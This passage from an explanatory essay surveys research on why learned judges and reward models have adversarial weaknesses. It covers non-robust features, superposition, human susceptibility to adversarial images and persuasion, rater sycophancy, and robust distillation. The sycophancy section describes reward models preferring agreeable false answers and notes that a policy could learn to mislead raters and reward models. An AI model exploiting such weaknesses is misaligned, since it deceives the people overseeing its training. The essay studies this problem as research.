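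A learned judge trained on another network's labels can pick up that network's fragile features through those labels. Human teachers do not use patterns that people cannot see, so if a judge trained on human labels relies on such patterns, it must have found them in the inputs, where they happen to correlate with the human verdicts.

Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks placed the theory within the broader principle that models learn correlations which hold in their training data but fail when conditions change. To show that such correlations can be invisible to people, they cited models that reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet using only fine detail, in images that look uniformly grey. They also warned that resistance to tiny changes is a narrow goal. Adversarial training made models more resistant to such changes but, in one set of tests, lowered accuracy on images with simulated fog from 85.7%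 to 55.3%. By the same reasoning, a reward model that withstands small changes of wording could still be easy to fool with a different layout or tone.

### How common are faults?

By the end of the exchange, nobody was defending the view that adversarial examples come only from features, but there was still disagreement about how much features and faults each contribute. Engstrom and colleagues said they had never claimed that faults could not cause adversarial examples, or that the dataset alone was responsible. Their thesis was that repairing faults would not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples.

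The researcher Rohin Shah, who reviewed the exchange in 2019, was more confident in the features theory than its authors were. Shah pointed out that a classifier could match more than 90% of the labels in Nakkiran's black-and-white task only by memorising errors, so training to 99.9% accuracy guaranteed a fault. Shah argued that networks seldom overfit this much on natural tasks with large, varied datasets, so faults should become rarer. Shah still expected adversarial examples to persist, because models would use different features from people.

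The argument is plausible for large image collections, but it may apply less well to reward models. Developers often train these models on only tens of thousands of comparisons, and the raters disagree with one another. Small datasets and inconsistent labels both make overfitting more likely.

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure the proportions directly. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting weights. They compared the group's average output on each image before and after it was altered. If the output changed about as much as it would between ordinary images of the two categories, they concluded that the attack had used features of the data. If it barely changed, they classed the adversarial example as a fault of the attacked network. The table shows the share of successful adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 for which the group's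 output moved by less than a tenth of the normal distance between categories.

| Largest change to each pixel value, in steps out of 255 | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Under ordinary training, most of the weakest successful attacks exploited faults, while stronger attacks relied almost entirely on features. Sharpness-aware training looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the error much. It removed many of the faults and raised robust accuracy under the weakest attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. But attacks on shared features succeeded with changes of the same average size as before, about 3 steps, compared with 13 for an adversarially trained network. At 8 steps, robust accuracy was below 1% with either ordinary or sharpness-aware training. This is good evidence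 that fixing faults leaves much of the problem in place.

Adversarial examples that exploit faults rather than useful features were also easier to undo. When Crawford and colleagues randomly cropped, rotated and recoloured adversarial examples, 85.7% of the fault-based ones, made by Nakkiran's method, returned to their correct label, while ordinary ones kept the wrong label 95.1% of the time.

The measurement treats agreement between networks as a sign of useful features, which is a weakness because all five networks shared an architecture and a training procedure. A fault that this procedure produces every time would count as a feature, so the figures for faults are better read as minimums.

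### Features that depend on the training method

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether non-robust features remain useful when a network is trained by a different method. They used classifiers trained on labels to create two versions of CIFAR-10, one made to contain only robust features and the other only non-robust features. They then trained networks on each version by four methods, three of which use no labels. In those three, the network fills in hidden parts of an image, matches different views of the same image, or removes noise. They then trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned. The table gives each classifier's accuracy as a fraction of the accuracy the same method reached with the original images.

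| Training method | Robust features only | Non-robust features only |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from labels | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Filling in hidden parts | 0.896 | 0.307 |
| Matching views | 0.791 | 0.433 |
| Removing noise | 0.831 | 0.512 |

Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method. Adversarial examples likewise transferred poorly between training methods, though they transferred well between architectures that had learned from labels.

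The result limits the features theory without refuting it. A network trained to fill in missing parts of a picture gains little from faint patterns that are useful only for predicting a label, so it would be expected to learn them less well than a classifier does. The theory could still apply to learned judges, because they train on labels and the patterns still predict labels. The result also implies that two judges trained by different methods may share fewer weaknesses than two reward models trained on the same comparisons.

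Li and colleagues also found that a classifier trained only on robust features is not robust to stronger attacks, as Crawford and colleagues did later. Li and colleagues' classifier had 15.71% robust accuracy under the kind of attack used in the original work, but only 3.65% under a stronger set.

### Superposition

A different explanation attributes the weakness to how a network stores features. Each layer represents its input as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many researchers think that each feature corresponds to a direction in this space. A space with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another. If a network stores more than 100 features there, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

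Overlap causes interference. Suppose feature i has activity aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with every direction of length 1. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ × (vᵢ · vⱼ),

where vᵢ · vⱼ measures how much the two directions overlap. On ordinary inputs few features are active at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many of them slightly. If 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, raising each by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading, as much as activating feature j fully. The arithmetic resembles the earlier example of the student with a thousand weak features, but there every weak feature helped to predict the verdict. Here the features that the attacker changes may have nothing to do with it.

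*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small networks became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as they packed more features into each dimension. The paper was "hesitant to speculate" about how much this mattered in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, proposed that superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions, might be the primary cause of the vulnerability. In their small networks, which represented 100 features in 20 dimensions, adversarial training reduced superposition. For a full-sized image classifier, they had only indirect measures. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that try to break a layer's activity down into a few features at a time. These reconstructed the activity of robust classifiers more accurately, which suggests that features overlap less in those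 classifiers. Strong attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis could not change the amount of superposition in the full-sized classifier, so they could not show that superposition caused its vulnerability.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled experiment, in which small networks had to decide which of several categories had the most evidence in its favour. When the networks had as many dimensions as categories, the categories' directions did not overlap, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer dimensions, attacks worked and closely matched the directions the theory predicted.

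They also tested why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were unrelated, each network arranged its features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% did. So even if superposition causes adversarial examples, networks trained on similar data can have the same weaknesses.

The evidence from realistic classifiers is mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 categories, overlaps in it predicted the pattern of the attacks well, with a correlation of 0.89, but the correlation was only 0.16 with ten dimensions. Yet *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that robust accuracy stayed low and roughly flat across these widths, so overlap in that layer cannot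 be the whole explanation. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. The training increased the estimated number of features by up to 100% in networks that distinguished two categories, and reduced it by up to 60% in networks that distinguished ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. These results count against a simple link between superposition and vulnerability, but they are hard to compare with Gorton and Lewis's because the two groups estimated the number of features differently.

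### The size of a machine's categories

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation of adversarial examples. The researchers examined the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a category such as "cat". CIFAR-10 images consist of 3,072 numbers, and for an ordinary network this set varied substantially in about 3,060 independent directions, while real photographs of one category varied in about 10. Most images in the network's set look like noise to a person. Because the set extends in nearly every direction, almost any photograph is close to some image that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

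Among 18 networks, those with smaller sets had higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust network's sets had about 250 dimensions. The pattern also appeared in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Its set for a string of random letters was about as large as its set for "a photo of a bedroom".

The comparison probably overstates the gap, because the human figure comes from photographs in a dataset and not from everything a person would accept as a cat. The correlation also does not show whether large sets cause vulnerability or are another symptom of it. But the finding does identify a limit of imitation, which is that people's verdicts on ordinary inputs cover a tiny part of all possible inputs, while a learned judge also gives confident verdicts on the rest.

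### Predictions for a learned judge

These explanations differ on what happens as a learned judge improves, meaning that it agrees with people more often on ordinary inputs. A judge that agreed with careful people on every possible input would have no introduced weaknesses, whatever usually causes them.

| Cause of the weakness | Effect of more accurate imitation | Would a second judge share the weakness? |
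|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features in the data | It remains, and may grow if the extra accuracy comes from fragile patterns. | Probably, if it learned from similar verdicts by a similar method. |
| Overfitting to errors or to too few verdicts | It shrinks as the verdicts become cleaner or more numerous. | Usually not, because each training run produces different faults. |
| Too little capacity to detect the cue people use | It shrinks once the model can detect the cue. | Yes, if the second judge has the same limitation. |
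| Superposition | It depends on the architecture, the size of the network and how training arranges the features. | Yes, if the data lead both networks to a similar arrangement. |
| Confident verdicts on inputs unlike any in training | Little change, unless training also covers such inputs. | Possibly, but on different inputs. |

A network may leave much of its space unused, so its size alone does not determine what superposition predicts. Stevinson and colleagues trained classifiers with 384 dimensions and increased a common penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions that carried most of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and overlaps between categories predicted the attacks much better.

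A developer could begin to separate these causes by training the same judge again from different random weights. If adversarial examples made for the first judge fail on the second, overfitting is the most likely cause, and averaging several judges should help. If they succeed, the cause could be either non-robust features or superposition, since either would let the examples transfer. The developer could then distinguish these two by training a wider network on the same verdicts. A weakness caused by superposition should shrink if the network uses the extra room, while one caused by non-robust features should remain, because those features are predictive patterns in the data.

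## Which weaknesses do people have, and do models copy them?

Calling a weakness "introduced" assumes that people would have judged the altered input correctly. Researchers have tested this assumption by showing people images made to fool neural networks. People resist these images far better than networks do, though not completely. People are easier to mislead with text and arguments, so a learned judge may well copy its raters' weaknesses.

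### Images shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether attacks on networks also mislead people who only glimpse an image. They altered photographs so that ten classifiers would mistake, for example, a cat for a dog. Each network had an extra first stage that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does, so the attack could not depend on detail that people cannot see. The largest change to any pixel value was 32 steps out of 255, which is noticeable but leaves the animal recognisable.

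The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns. They then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The experiment had four conditions:

| Picture | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | How often people err after so short a look | Some errors |
| Photograph altered towards the other option | Whether the attack causes more errors | Lower average accuracy than with the originals |
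| The same alteration, turned upside down before it was added | Whether any disturbance of that size would do the same | Higher average accuracy than with the real attack |
| Unrelated photograph, such as an aeroplane, altered towards one option | Whether the attack pushes people towards a particular answer | People chose the targeted option more than half the time |

The last condition is the most informative. Neither button was correct, so a loss of picture quality alone would not favour the targeted answer.

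The attack reduced people's accuracy modestly. In the cat-and-dog sessions, 22 of 35 people did worse with the real attack than with the upside-down one. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) describe what appears to be the same experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, and report that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points. The attack succeeded on 57% to 89% of images against two networks that had not been used to design it. Elsayed and colleagues say that people with unlimited time generally still recognised the original object.

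### Guessing what a machine saw

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess which label a network had given to a strange image. In the first of eight experiments, participants saw 48 patterns that look like nonsense but that a network confidently classified as objects such as bagels or pinwheels. Choosing between the network's label and a random alternative, they picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

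For most of the other experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported how many participants beat chance, which makes the agreement look stronger than it was. When participants chose from all 48 labels, 88% beat chance. But Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that a participant who matched the network on two images counted as beating chance. They recalculated the average agreement as about 10%, compared with 2% for guessing.

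Dujmović and colleagues then took ten of the images and offered people wrong answers that shared the images' obvious colours and shapes. For an image containing a fluorescent orange curve, which the network had labelled "volcano", the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. A group that saw randomly chosen alternatives agreed 49.8% of the time. People had apparently been making educated guesses from superficial features.

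Even strong agreement would not have shown that people were fooled. Zhou and Firestone note that a person can say a cloud looks like a dog without believing it is one, whereas a classifier has to pick a label. They also doubt that people could decipher attacks that change every pixel slightly, the kind used in most of the experiments on non-robust features.

### Small biases under unlimited viewing

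Veerabadran and colleagues tested those smaller changes with no limit on viewing time. In one of their experiments, 389 people compared two versions of the same photograph, which might show an omelette. The researchers had altered one version so that networks would classify it as, for example, a cat, and the other so that networks would classify it as a truck. In some blocks of trials people chose the version that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck.

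Both versions showed the same omelette, so people could not choose between them by their visible content. Even so, when no pixel value changed by more than 2 steps out of 255, people chose the version that the networks favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that had not been used to design the attack chose it 85.3% of the time. The human bias was tiny but statistically reliable, and it grew with larger alterations.

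The experiment measures a preference between two odd pictures, so it doesn't show that anyone mistook an omelette for a cat. When people had to name the object in a single altered image, they made relatively few errors, even with changes of up to 16 steps.

The result qualifies the idea that networks rely on patterns people cannot see. These patterns can sway people slightly, even if people don't notice them. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. If so, people and networks partly share the weakness, but the networks need not have copied it from human labels, because people and networks could each have picked it up from images.

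### A strict definition of a human adversarial example

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, argue that none of this amounts to an adversarial example for people. They apply the definition used for machines, which starts with any image i that a person classifies correctly and any other category t chosen in advance. A targeted adversarial example is an altered image i + δ that the person classifies as t, where δ changes no pixel by more than a small limit ε. Ambiguous pictures and optical illusions do not qualify because they depend on particular images, whereas attacks on networks work on almost any image.

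Wichmann and Geirhos limited changes to an image to ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 steps out of 255. Within that limit, they made a standard network classify a photograph of bananas as a crocodile. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no such change would make a person do the same. To refute it, someone would have to show people the altered photograph in the centre of their vision for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and get them to choose "crocodile" over "banana".

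The alterations in Elsayed and colleagues' main test were more than 12 times this limit. Wichmann and Geirhos add that people were right only about 75% of the time even on the unaltered photographs, and that the paired categories were similar. Veerabadran and colleagues' smallest alterations were within the limit, but they moved people's choices by only two percentage points. So the existing evidence is compatible with the conjecture.

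It does not prove the conjecture, though, because nobody has been able to attack a person the way researchers attack a network. An attacker can calculate how each pixel affects a network's output and adjust the image accordingly. The human experiments instead tested whether images designed to fool networks also fooled people. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that people might have serious weaknesses that this method misses.

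For image classifiers, the borrowed attacks are still the relevant test. They show that alterations which reverse a network's classification usually don't change a careful person's judgement, as must be the case if the network introduced the weakness rather than copying it from people. They don't show whether people have other weaknesses that nobody has found.

### Persuasive text and false claims

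People are less reliable when they judge arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed the position by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

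| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in percentage points | Additional change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

People may change their minds for good reasons, so a change of opinion is not necessarily an error, and the evidence on false claims is more relevant to learned judges. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

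The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did.

The AI systems' effect was mostly temporary, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. But a rater usually gives a verdict straight after reading an answer, when the effect is strongest. If raters reward an answer for making many claims, whether or not the claims are true, a model trained on their verdicts will probably do the same. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this, and their participants were having conversations rather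 than grading answers. Professional raters with time and access to sources might do better.

### Raters who prefer agreement

A more direct test concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who ought to be corrected. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They used GPT-4 to describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then estimated statistically how each feature affected people's choices. People favoured truthful answers, but agreement with the user's beliefs was also consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer they preferred. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

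Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers who compared the false answers with the explained corrections, without internet access, also usually chose the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

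Only the 45% figure therefore has a human parallel. The crowd-workers never saw the bare corrections behind the 95% figure, and they too might have preferred a detailed false answer to a short true one. The false answers were unusually strong, because the researchers generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that another reward model scored highest. This selection could have favoured answers that exploit weaknesses specific to reward models.

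Later work suggests that the human bias is smaller and less uniform than the early results implied. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated cases where agreement was appropriate from cases where it was not. They examined three sets of human comparisons: HH-RLHF, in which crowd-workers chose the more helpful answer; Chatbot Arena, in which members of the public voted on answers to their own questions; and Community Alignment, a study of differing values with annotators from five countries. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

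| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right. When the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured agreement, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured disagreement. A reward model could learn a strong bias towards agreement or almost none, depending on whose preferences it is trained on. These results rely on a language-model judge, which matched the majority verdict of three human graders on 92% of 299 test items.

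### How a rater's bias reaches the model

The Bradley–Terry formula shows how a slight bias in human verdicts can turn into a consistent error. Suppose raters compare a correct answer with an agreeable but false one. Judged on accuracy alone, the correct answer deserves a score g points higher. Raters also give the agreeable answer an unearned bonus of b points. They then choose the correct answer with probability

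P(correct preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g − b))).

Suppose b is 0.4. On an easy question, where raters can clearly see the error, g might be 1, and they choose the correct answer 65% of the time instead of the 73% they would reach without the bias. On a hard question, where they barely notice the error, g might be 0.2. Then g − b is −0.2, and they choose the correct answer only 45% of the time.

A reward model that fits these choices perfectly learns only the difference g − b, so on the hard question it scores the false answer 0.2 points higher. Individual raters would prefer the false answer 55% of the time, but a developer who always picks the higher-scoring answer would get the false one every time. More choices from similar raters would only make the estimate of −0.2 more precise. A policy trained to score higher on this reward model could learn to mislead both the raters and the model.

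A reward model can also become sycophantic when its raters are not. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that if users' claims in a dataset are mostly valid, raters will rightly prefer answers that agree with those claims. The model may then learn to reward agreement in general, even when the claims are false. Training would have introduced this weakness, though it would look the same as one copied from biased raters.

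Instructions to a language-model judge may also cause a bias towards agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that might lead a judge to reward agreement. They trained a small language model with grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained with instructions emphasising the values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions, so the result shows that instructions can cause the bias, but not that they usually do.

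### Finding human weaknesses in a model of people

To learn where a bias came from, an experimenter can attack the model and then try the same attack on people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did this for simple decisions:

1. They recorded people's choices in an ordinary version of a task and trained a small neural network to predict each next choice from what had happened so far.
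2. They trained an adversary against this imitation, using reinforcement learning to find ways of steering its choices.
3. They used the adversary on new people, who had not supplied any of the training data.

The adversary could practise on the imitation hundreds of thousands of times, which would be impractical with people. This avoids the main difficulty in the image studies.

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw whether their choice had earned a reward. The adversary tried to make them favour one square, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. Its main trick was to place the other square's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to choose it, so the person rarely saw them.

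| Task | People imitated | New people tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | They chose the target square 70% of the time; no bias would give 50% |
| Pressing a key for a common signal but not for a rare one | 770 | 139 | They made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare signals came at random |
| Investing with a partner who could keep or return the proceeds | 232 | 209 | The adversary, playing the partner, earned more than under random play |

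In all three tasks, a weakness found in the imitation also existed in people. The first task also provides evidence that the imitation had copied the weakness from them. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second imitation on the choices of a simple learning algorithm instead of people. The adversary developed against that imitation steered the algorithm to the target square 73.4% of the time, but its success rate was only 58.1% against the imitation of people. The adversary developed for people succeeded only 55.2% of the time against an imitation of the algorithm. The imitation's weakness therefore depended on whose choices it was trained on, as one would expect if it had copied the weakness.

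### Separating copied from introduced weaknesses

An attack that fools a model may work less well on people without failing completely, so the sizes of the two effects show how much of the weakness is shared:

| Attack | Model's choices that followed the attack | People's choices that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering between two squares (Dezfouli and colleagues) | 76.4% | 70% |
| Altering images by up to 2 steps (Veerabadran and colleagues) | 85.3% | 52% |

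Each figure would be 50% if there were no effect. People showed about three-quarters of the model's bias in the task with the squares and about 6% of it in the image task. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but people mostly share the first weakness, while the second is mostly limited to the networks.

The remaining gap of 6.4 points in the first task could be a small introduced weakness. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that it may instead have arisen because the people they tested differed from those they imitated. The result for the learning algorithm supports this explanation. The same algorithm was used in training and testing, and the gap between it and its imitation was only 0.4 points.

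The close match may depend on how simple the task was. The imitation saw only a short list of choices and rewards, which contains far fewer irrelevant patterns to learn than an image or an essay. Dezfouli and colleagues also warn that an adversary can push an imitation into situations unlike its training data, where its predictions about people may be wrong. Unlike developers of reward models, they kept their networks very small to limit this problem.

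An experimenter running such a test also has to specify which people to compare with the model. Raters often work quickly, and a model trained on their hurried verdicts may copy a weakness that the same raters would not show with more time. The experimenter should therefore try the attack on people under the original rating conditions, and again on people who have time and sources to check the answer. If the attack works only on the hurried raters, the model has copied a weakness that more careful labelling could remove.

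Weaknesses are harder to trace in a language-model judge that works from a prompt alone, because there is no particular group of raters to test. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* compares people with language models on decisions involving default options and recommendations. The models behaved differently from people and often more erratically. Some decided before gathering any information, and others paid for far too much of it. Giving the models examples of more human-like behaviour reduced some of these extremes but did little to reduce their sensitivity to nudges.

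How a developer can fix a weakness depends on where it came from. If the model copied it from people, the developer has to improve the human verdicts themselves. Security amplification, a proposal for combining many small human judgements into one that is harder to fool, has the same aim. If training introduced the weakness, people already judge the altered inputs correctly, and the developer can add their verdicts to the training data.

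## Does a model that imitates a robust judge become robust?

People usually resist small alterations to an image, but a model that imitates them closely may not. When the teacher is another network, experimenters can attack both teacher and student and compare their robust accuracy. Some students were nearly as robust as their teachers, while others had almost no robustness. The result depended heavily on how uncertain the teacher was and on whether the student was trained on altered images.

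### Imitating a robust network on ordinary images

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, trained students to reproduce a teacher's probabilities on ordinary images, without showing them any adversarial examples. Most of the students used MobileNetV2, a small network suited to phones. The teachers were ResNet18, with about five times as many weights, and WideResNet, with about 20 times as many. The robust teachers had gone through adversarial training, one of them with a variant called TRADES, which penalises a network for changing its output when an attacker alters the image.

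The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The results are for CIFAR-10, except those in the last row, which are for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories.

| Teacher | Student | Teacher, no attack | Teacher, under attack | Student, no attack | Student, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet18 | MobileNetV2 | 94.75% | 0.0% | 93.53% | 0.0% |
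| Robust ResNet18 | ResNet18 | 76.54% | 44.46% | 76.13% | 40.13% |
| Robust ResNet18 | MobileNetV2 | 76.54% | 44.46% | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| Robust WideResNet | MobileNetV2 | 84.41% | 45.75% | 92.49% | 5.46% |
| Robust WideResNet (TRADES) | MobileNetV2 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 85.60% | 21.69% |
| Robust WideResNet (CIFAR-100) | MobileNetV2 | 59.90% | 28.36% | 25.54% | 1.30% |

The students of the ordinary teacher had no robustness. An earlier technique, defensive distillation, had seemed to protect networks even without a robust teacher, but Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke it with stronger attacks. According to Goldblum and colleagues, the technique had only masked the gradients that attackers use to find adversarial examples.

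The small student reached 86% of its teacher's robust accuracy when the teacher was the robust ResNet18, but only 12% when the teacher was the first WideResNet, which was slightly more robust than the ResNet18. A teacher's robustness is therefore a poor predictor of its students' robustness.

Developers often train a student on a mixture of the teacher's outputs and the ordinary labels, which improves accuracy. Goldblum and colleagues varied the mixture for the small student of the robust ResNet18:

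| Weight on ordinary labels | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| 1% | 82.93% | 28.36% |
| 5% | 91.58% | 9.65% |
| 10% | 92.34% | 7.96% |
| 50% | 92.14% | 2.73% |

Giving the labels 5% of the weight removed three-quarters of the student's robustness. On CIFAR-100, the same weight raised ordinary accuracy from 25.54% to 75.94% and cut robust accuracy from 1.30% to 0.02%.

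### The value of an uncertain teacher

The students' accuracy on ordinary images may help explain why the teachers differed so much. The ResNet18 teacher and its small student were about equally accurate. The first WideResNet teacher was right on 84.41% of ordinary test images, but its student reached 92.49%, about what training on ordinary labels would have produced. A faithful imitation would have repeated more of the teacher's mistakes. One likely reason is that the large teacher had fitted its own training images so closely that its answers on them were nearly certain and nearly all correct, which made imitating them hardly different from training on the labels.

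A student has more to match when its teacher is uncertain. For example, a robust teacher might rate a blurry photograph as 55% cat and 40% dog. Non-robust features may help predict that the animal is a cat, but they do not predict the teacher's uncertainty, because the teacher barely uses them. A student that relied on them would be too confident and match the teacher poorly.

In the earlier worked example, the judge reported only the sign of x1, which the weak features could also predict. If x1 varied in size between inputs and the judge reported its exact value, the weak features could no longer replace x1, because they carry information only about its sign.

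Training on the teacher's outputs for more images also makes the student more robust. Flipping and cropping the training images raised the small student's robust accuracy from 32.05% to 38.21%. Adding adversarial examples made from the teacher brought it only to 38.33%.

### Matching the teacher's gradients

A student can agree with its teacher on every training image and still respond differently to a small change. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, proved a limit on how far apart the two can be. Let S(x) be the student's penalty on image x, such as the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, and let T(x) be the teacher's. For any change ε no larger than δ,

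|S(x + ε) − T(x + ε)| ≤ S(x) + T(x) + δ‖g_S − g_T‖ + γ_S + γ_T.

The right-hand side has three parts:

- S(x) + T(x) is the sum of the two penalties on the unaltered image. Penalties are never negative, so the difference between them cannot exceed their sum.
- g_S and g_T are the gradients, which list how fast each network's penalty changes as each pixel value changes. ‖g_S − g_T‖ measures how much the two lists differ. A change of size δ can widen the gap between the penalties by at most δ times this amount, as long as both penalties change in a straight line.
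- γ_S and γ_T correct for the fact that they do not. Each is the largest error that the straight-line estimate makes within a distance δ of the image.

Plain distillation trains only the student's answers to unaltered images, so it directly reduces only the student's part of the first sum. Shao and colleagues added a training penalty for any difference between the student's gradient and the teacher's. They proved that the student is at least as robust as the teacher if it learns its task perfectly and both networks behave like straight lines around each image. This makes sense because the value and slope of a straight line at one point determine the rest of it.

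They measured the student's terms on CIFAR-10 with a TRADES-trained WideResNet as the teacher. In the last two rows, the student was also trained on adversarial examples.

| Training | Penalty, no attack | Gradient difference | Straight-line error | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels only | 0.364 | 4.099 | 21.691 | 0.00% |
| Plain distillation | 0.218 | 1.958 | 10.286 | 5.97% |
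| Gradient matching | 0.235 | 0.587 | 4.914 | 17.81% |
| Distillation under attack | 0.261 | 0.569 | 3.034 | 20.73% |
| Both | 0.285 | 0.377 | 2.442 | 27.50% |

Plain distillation gave the lowest penalty on unaltered images, but robust accuracy followed the other two terms. The formula therefore helps explain why a good imitation can be fragile, but it is too loose to guarantee robustness. A network is certain to choose the correct label only if its penalty is below 0.69, which means it gives that label a probability above one half. The straight-line error alone averages 2.442, even in the best case.

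The improvement from 5.97% to 17.81% also depends on the choice of baseline. Shao and colleagues gave the ordinary labels half the weight in plain distillation. Goldblum and colleagues used the same student design and what appears to be the same teacher, but no labels, and reached 21.69% without matching gradients, but their student was less accurate on unaltered images, at 85.60% compared with 93.03%. Gradient matching is useful here mainly because it adds some robustness without losing accuracy.

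The benefit was larger on ImageNet. With changes of less than one step out of 255, a student of an adversarially trained teacher had a robust accuracy of 1.5% after plain distillation and 37.5% after gradient matching, compared with 59.4% for the teacher. A network of the same design trained without a teacher reached 2.0%, so plain distillation had passed on no measurable robustness. However, gradient matching also lowered the student's ordinary accuracy from 66.3% to 54.2%.

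Some of the gain may not come from the teacher's robustness. A teacher network without adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 6.0% under a strong set of attacks, but its gradient-matched student reached 25.0%. Penalising differences in gradients may make a student's responses smoother, whatever the teacher.

### Training the student under attack

Goldblum and colleagues also combined distillation with adversarial training, teaching the student to give each altered image the teacher's answer for the original. With the robust ResNet18 as teacher, the small student reached a robust accuracy of 50.22%, higher than the teacher's 44.46%. On CIFAR-100, the method raised the student's robust accuracy from 1.30% to 27.64%, almost matching the teacher's.

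Most of this robustness comes from training on altered images. The same small network reached 46.90% on CIFAR-10 through adversarial training on ordinary labels, with no teacher. It still reached 44.61% when its teacher was an ordinary ResNet18 with no robustness.

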